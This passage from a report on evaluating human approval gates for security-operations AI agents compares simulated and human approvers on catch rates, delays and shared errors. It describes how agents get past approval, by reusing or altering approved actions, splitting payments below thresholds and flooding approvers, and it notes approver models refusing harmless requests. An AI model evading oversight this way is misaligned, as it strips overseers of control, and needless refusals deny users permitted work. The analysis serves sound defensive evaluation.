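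In the illustrative day of 60 proposals, six are wrong. The table shows what different approvers would do with them.

| Approver | Wrong actions that run each day | Correct actions refused each day |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed accuracy, as in the model by Aljumaily and colleagues | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Aided analysts in Microsoft's email trial | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Testers in Anthropic's coding study | 5.2 | Not reported |
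| Always approves | 6 | 0 |

A paper that used the perfect approver would report that the gate stops every mistake. If the approver caught 46% of mistakes instead, 54% would get through, and at Anthropic's 13.6% catch rate, about 86% would. Those two rates come from judging emails and coding commands, so the rate in a SOC could be higher or lower than both.

If the company can tolerate an average of one wrong action a day, the reviewer must catch an average of at least five of the six, or about 83%. If there are exactly six wrong proposals every day and the reviewer's misses are independent, more than one will still get through on about a quarter of days. To let through no more than one on 95% of days, the reviewer would have to catch about 94% of wrong proposals.

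The error can also change which policy looks best. In the payment-server example, forbidding the agent to isolate the server costs an average of $4,500 per proposal. With a perfect approver who answers instantly, the gate appears to cost $15, the cost of the review alone. Including the delay raises that to $465. With the earlier reviewer, who has a 46% catch rate, the gate costs $6,068, more than forbidding the action.

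### Other things a simulated approver can hide

A program that simulates the approver answers at once. Kodathala and colleagues measured 3.5 milliseconds for their software to respond to an action that needs approval, which they say excludes the time a person would take to read the request and decide. One analyst who receives five requests an hour would take an average of 60 minutes to respond.

Simulated approvers are also always available, unlike human analysts. Suppose one request in five goes unanswered, and the software doesn't act without an answer. This blocks wrong and correct actions alike. The apparent catch rate rises from 46% to 57%, but the share of correct actions blocked also rises, from 5% to 24%, or 13 of the day's 54. An evaluation that reported only the catch rate would make this gate look better than a gate with an analyst always available.

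Evaluations with simulated approvers can also miss false rejections. In the authorisation study, the designs that tie an approval to one exact action completed all 97 harmless tasks when tested with simple approvers. The language models, however, refused 16% of harmless requests, or about 2% excluding refusals caused by placeholder text.

#### Shared mistakes

If the agent and the simulated approver are similar models, they may misread the same evidence. Suppose each judges the same 60 cases and gets six wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the approver will repeat 10% of the agent's errors on average and catch the other 90%. If it repeats 60% of them, it will catch only 40%. Its overall accuracy is 90% in both situations, so readers can't tell from accuracy alone how many of the agent's errors it catches.

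Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem if they are all given the same incomplete evidence. In the authorisation study, models from nine vendors all missed the attack when the agent's description left out an added recipient, hid part of the action or misrepresented it. Most simulated approvers can't look for evidence elsewhere, as an analyst can.

Ghanem proposes comparing how often human reviewers miss real mistakes with how often they miss invented ones. The same comparison, run on a simulated approver, could reveal mistakes that the approver shares with the agent.

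### Comparing simulated people with real ones

Most research on whether language models behave like people concerns customers and ordinary users. The following studies test the assumption that a model can stand in for a person who works with an agent, but none of them involved analysts approving containment.

The choice of simulator alone can change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same customer-service agent with different models playing the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of 115 shopping tasks with one model and 75.9% with another.

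*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty and tended to adjust quietly when the agent made a mistake, while people were more likely to object. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

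Zhou and colleagues also combined several measures of behaviour, task success and feedback into a similarity score from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, although within OpenAI's GPT series they tended to be. We therefore can't assume, without testing, that a newer model will make a better stand-in.

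Simulated users' reluctance to object matters most for approval, because a reviewer's job is to object to an agent's mistakes. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a simulated user asks two agents for a video channel package that includes a logo and a banner. The image tool fails for both agents. One still delivers files, while the other supplies only prompts for making the images. The simulated user responds about equally positively to both.

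The test closest to approval measures whether people rely on an AI's answer. In an earlier experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, which expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, and chose whether to use the rest or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects. Wang and Hu (2026) gave language models the same choice in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*

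The models often chose very differently from people, and from each other. These are the shares that relied on the AI for college mathematics:

| Certainty expressed | People | Qwen 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90.1% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 9.2% | 94.8% |
| Weak | 14.6% | 0% | 83.3% |

An evaluator who simulated the approver with Phi 3.5 might conclude that people accept nearly everything, but with Qwen 7B the same evaluator might conclude that people trust nothing. In a more controlled version of the test, even the best model's rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

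The model was also poor at predicting how much reliance would differ between subjects. Its average error was 8.3 points, whereas assuming that the subject made no difference would give an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

Another model ranked the 15 combinations of subject and certainty in nearly the same order as people did, but its rates were off by an average of 30.9 points. A simulator like that might help a team choose which of several request designs to test first, but the team couldn't use it to determine whether reviewers would catch 40% or 70% of mistakes. Wang and Hu tested only older open models on one task, and current models may do better.

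### When simulation understates performance

Simulated people can make an agent look better or worse than real people do. For this comparison, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the US. On one group of moderate tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% with people.

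Chance may explain part of both gaps. Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty from five simulated runs of each task, and a task that failed five times might have succeeded on the sixth. Still, relying on averages can be misleading. Because of how they chose the tasks, the simulated success rate averaged 50%. That is only about five points above the 45.2% with people, but the typical gap at a given level of difficulty was 15 points.

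A simulated approver can also be worse than a real analyst. In the data-migration example, a real analyst could phone the server's owner. An evaluation that doesn't let the approver ask questions leaves out one of the best reasons to have a human approver.

### What simulation can establish

Simulating the approver works well for testing whether the software does what it should. In several tests by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent changed or reused an action after the approver had agreed to it. These attacks always succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to a particular action, but replacing the details or reusing an old approval always failed when it was. The approver's judgement can't affect these results, because the attacks happen after the decision.

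The tests of the rule engine are useful in the same way. When the developers interrupted the system mid-response, it checked whether the firewall had already blocked the address, instead of repeating the block. If it couldn't tell, it held the case for a person. The developers could test this without an analyst.

Simulation can also set bounds on how safe a design is. If a design is safe enough with an approver who accepts everything, a team can use it without knowing how carefully people check. Hiring or training better reviewers won't fix a design that isn't safe enough with a perfect approver. In the authorisation study, an agent could split a large payment into pieces too small to need approval. This attack succeeded every time under every design because the software never requested approval. Limiting the total amount stopped it completely.

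For most gates, the answer will lie between those extremes, and the team will need to know how people behave.

### What an evaluation should report

A report should begin with the results without an approval gate, so readers can see how much harm the agent would do by itself. An agent that makes very few mistakes can have an excellent safety record even if the gate is useless. *The Verifiable Action Card* includes results without a gate.

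The evaluation should next test an approver who always says yes. Comparing this result with the no-gate result shows how much protection comes from the software alone. The test could also expose a weakness in *The Verifiable Action Card*. If a web page changes the recipient after the user approves a payment, the software stops the payment and asks again, but a user who always says yes will approve the changed payment too.

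The report should then give results across a range of catch rates, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and for more than one false rejection rate. Researchers should rerun the evaluation at each rate instead of scaling one result, because an agent may try again after a refusal. If an approver catches 80% of wrong requests and each decision is independent, an agent that makes a wrong request five times will get at least one approval 67% of the time. In the authorisation study, flooding the approver with requests always worked when requests were unlimited, and worked 45–60% of the time with limits.

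Reporting the catch rate at which the conclusion changes also helps. "The gate is worthwhile if reviewers catch more than 62% of wrong proposals" is more useful to a security team than a single safety score, because the team can compare that threshold with its own reviewers' catch rate in seeded tests.

The report should also state the assumed delay and the share of unanswered requests. Hsu and colleagues suggest similar measurements for agents that work alone and hand over to a person when necessary. They propose recording how long the person takes to acknowledge the handover and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. If a language model plays the approver, the report should name the model and include its instructions, and the evaluators should repeat the test with a model from a different vendor.

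Finally, a small study with people can show where in the range the real value probably lies. Yan's original randomized sample of 94 people was large enough to detect that those who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer excessive actions, by 25 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 40). In a study of a containment gate, the participants should be analysts who can look things up as they would at work.

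Twenty analysts could each judge five wrong proposals from a large pool, mixed with many more correct ones. If they caught 46 of the 100 wrong proposals, the plausible range for the catch rate would be about 36% to 56%, or somewhat wider if a few analysts did much worse than the rest. With simulation alone, the number of wrong actions getting through each day in the illustrative SOC could be anywhere from zero to six. This study would narrow the range to between 2.6 and 3.8, well above a limit of one.
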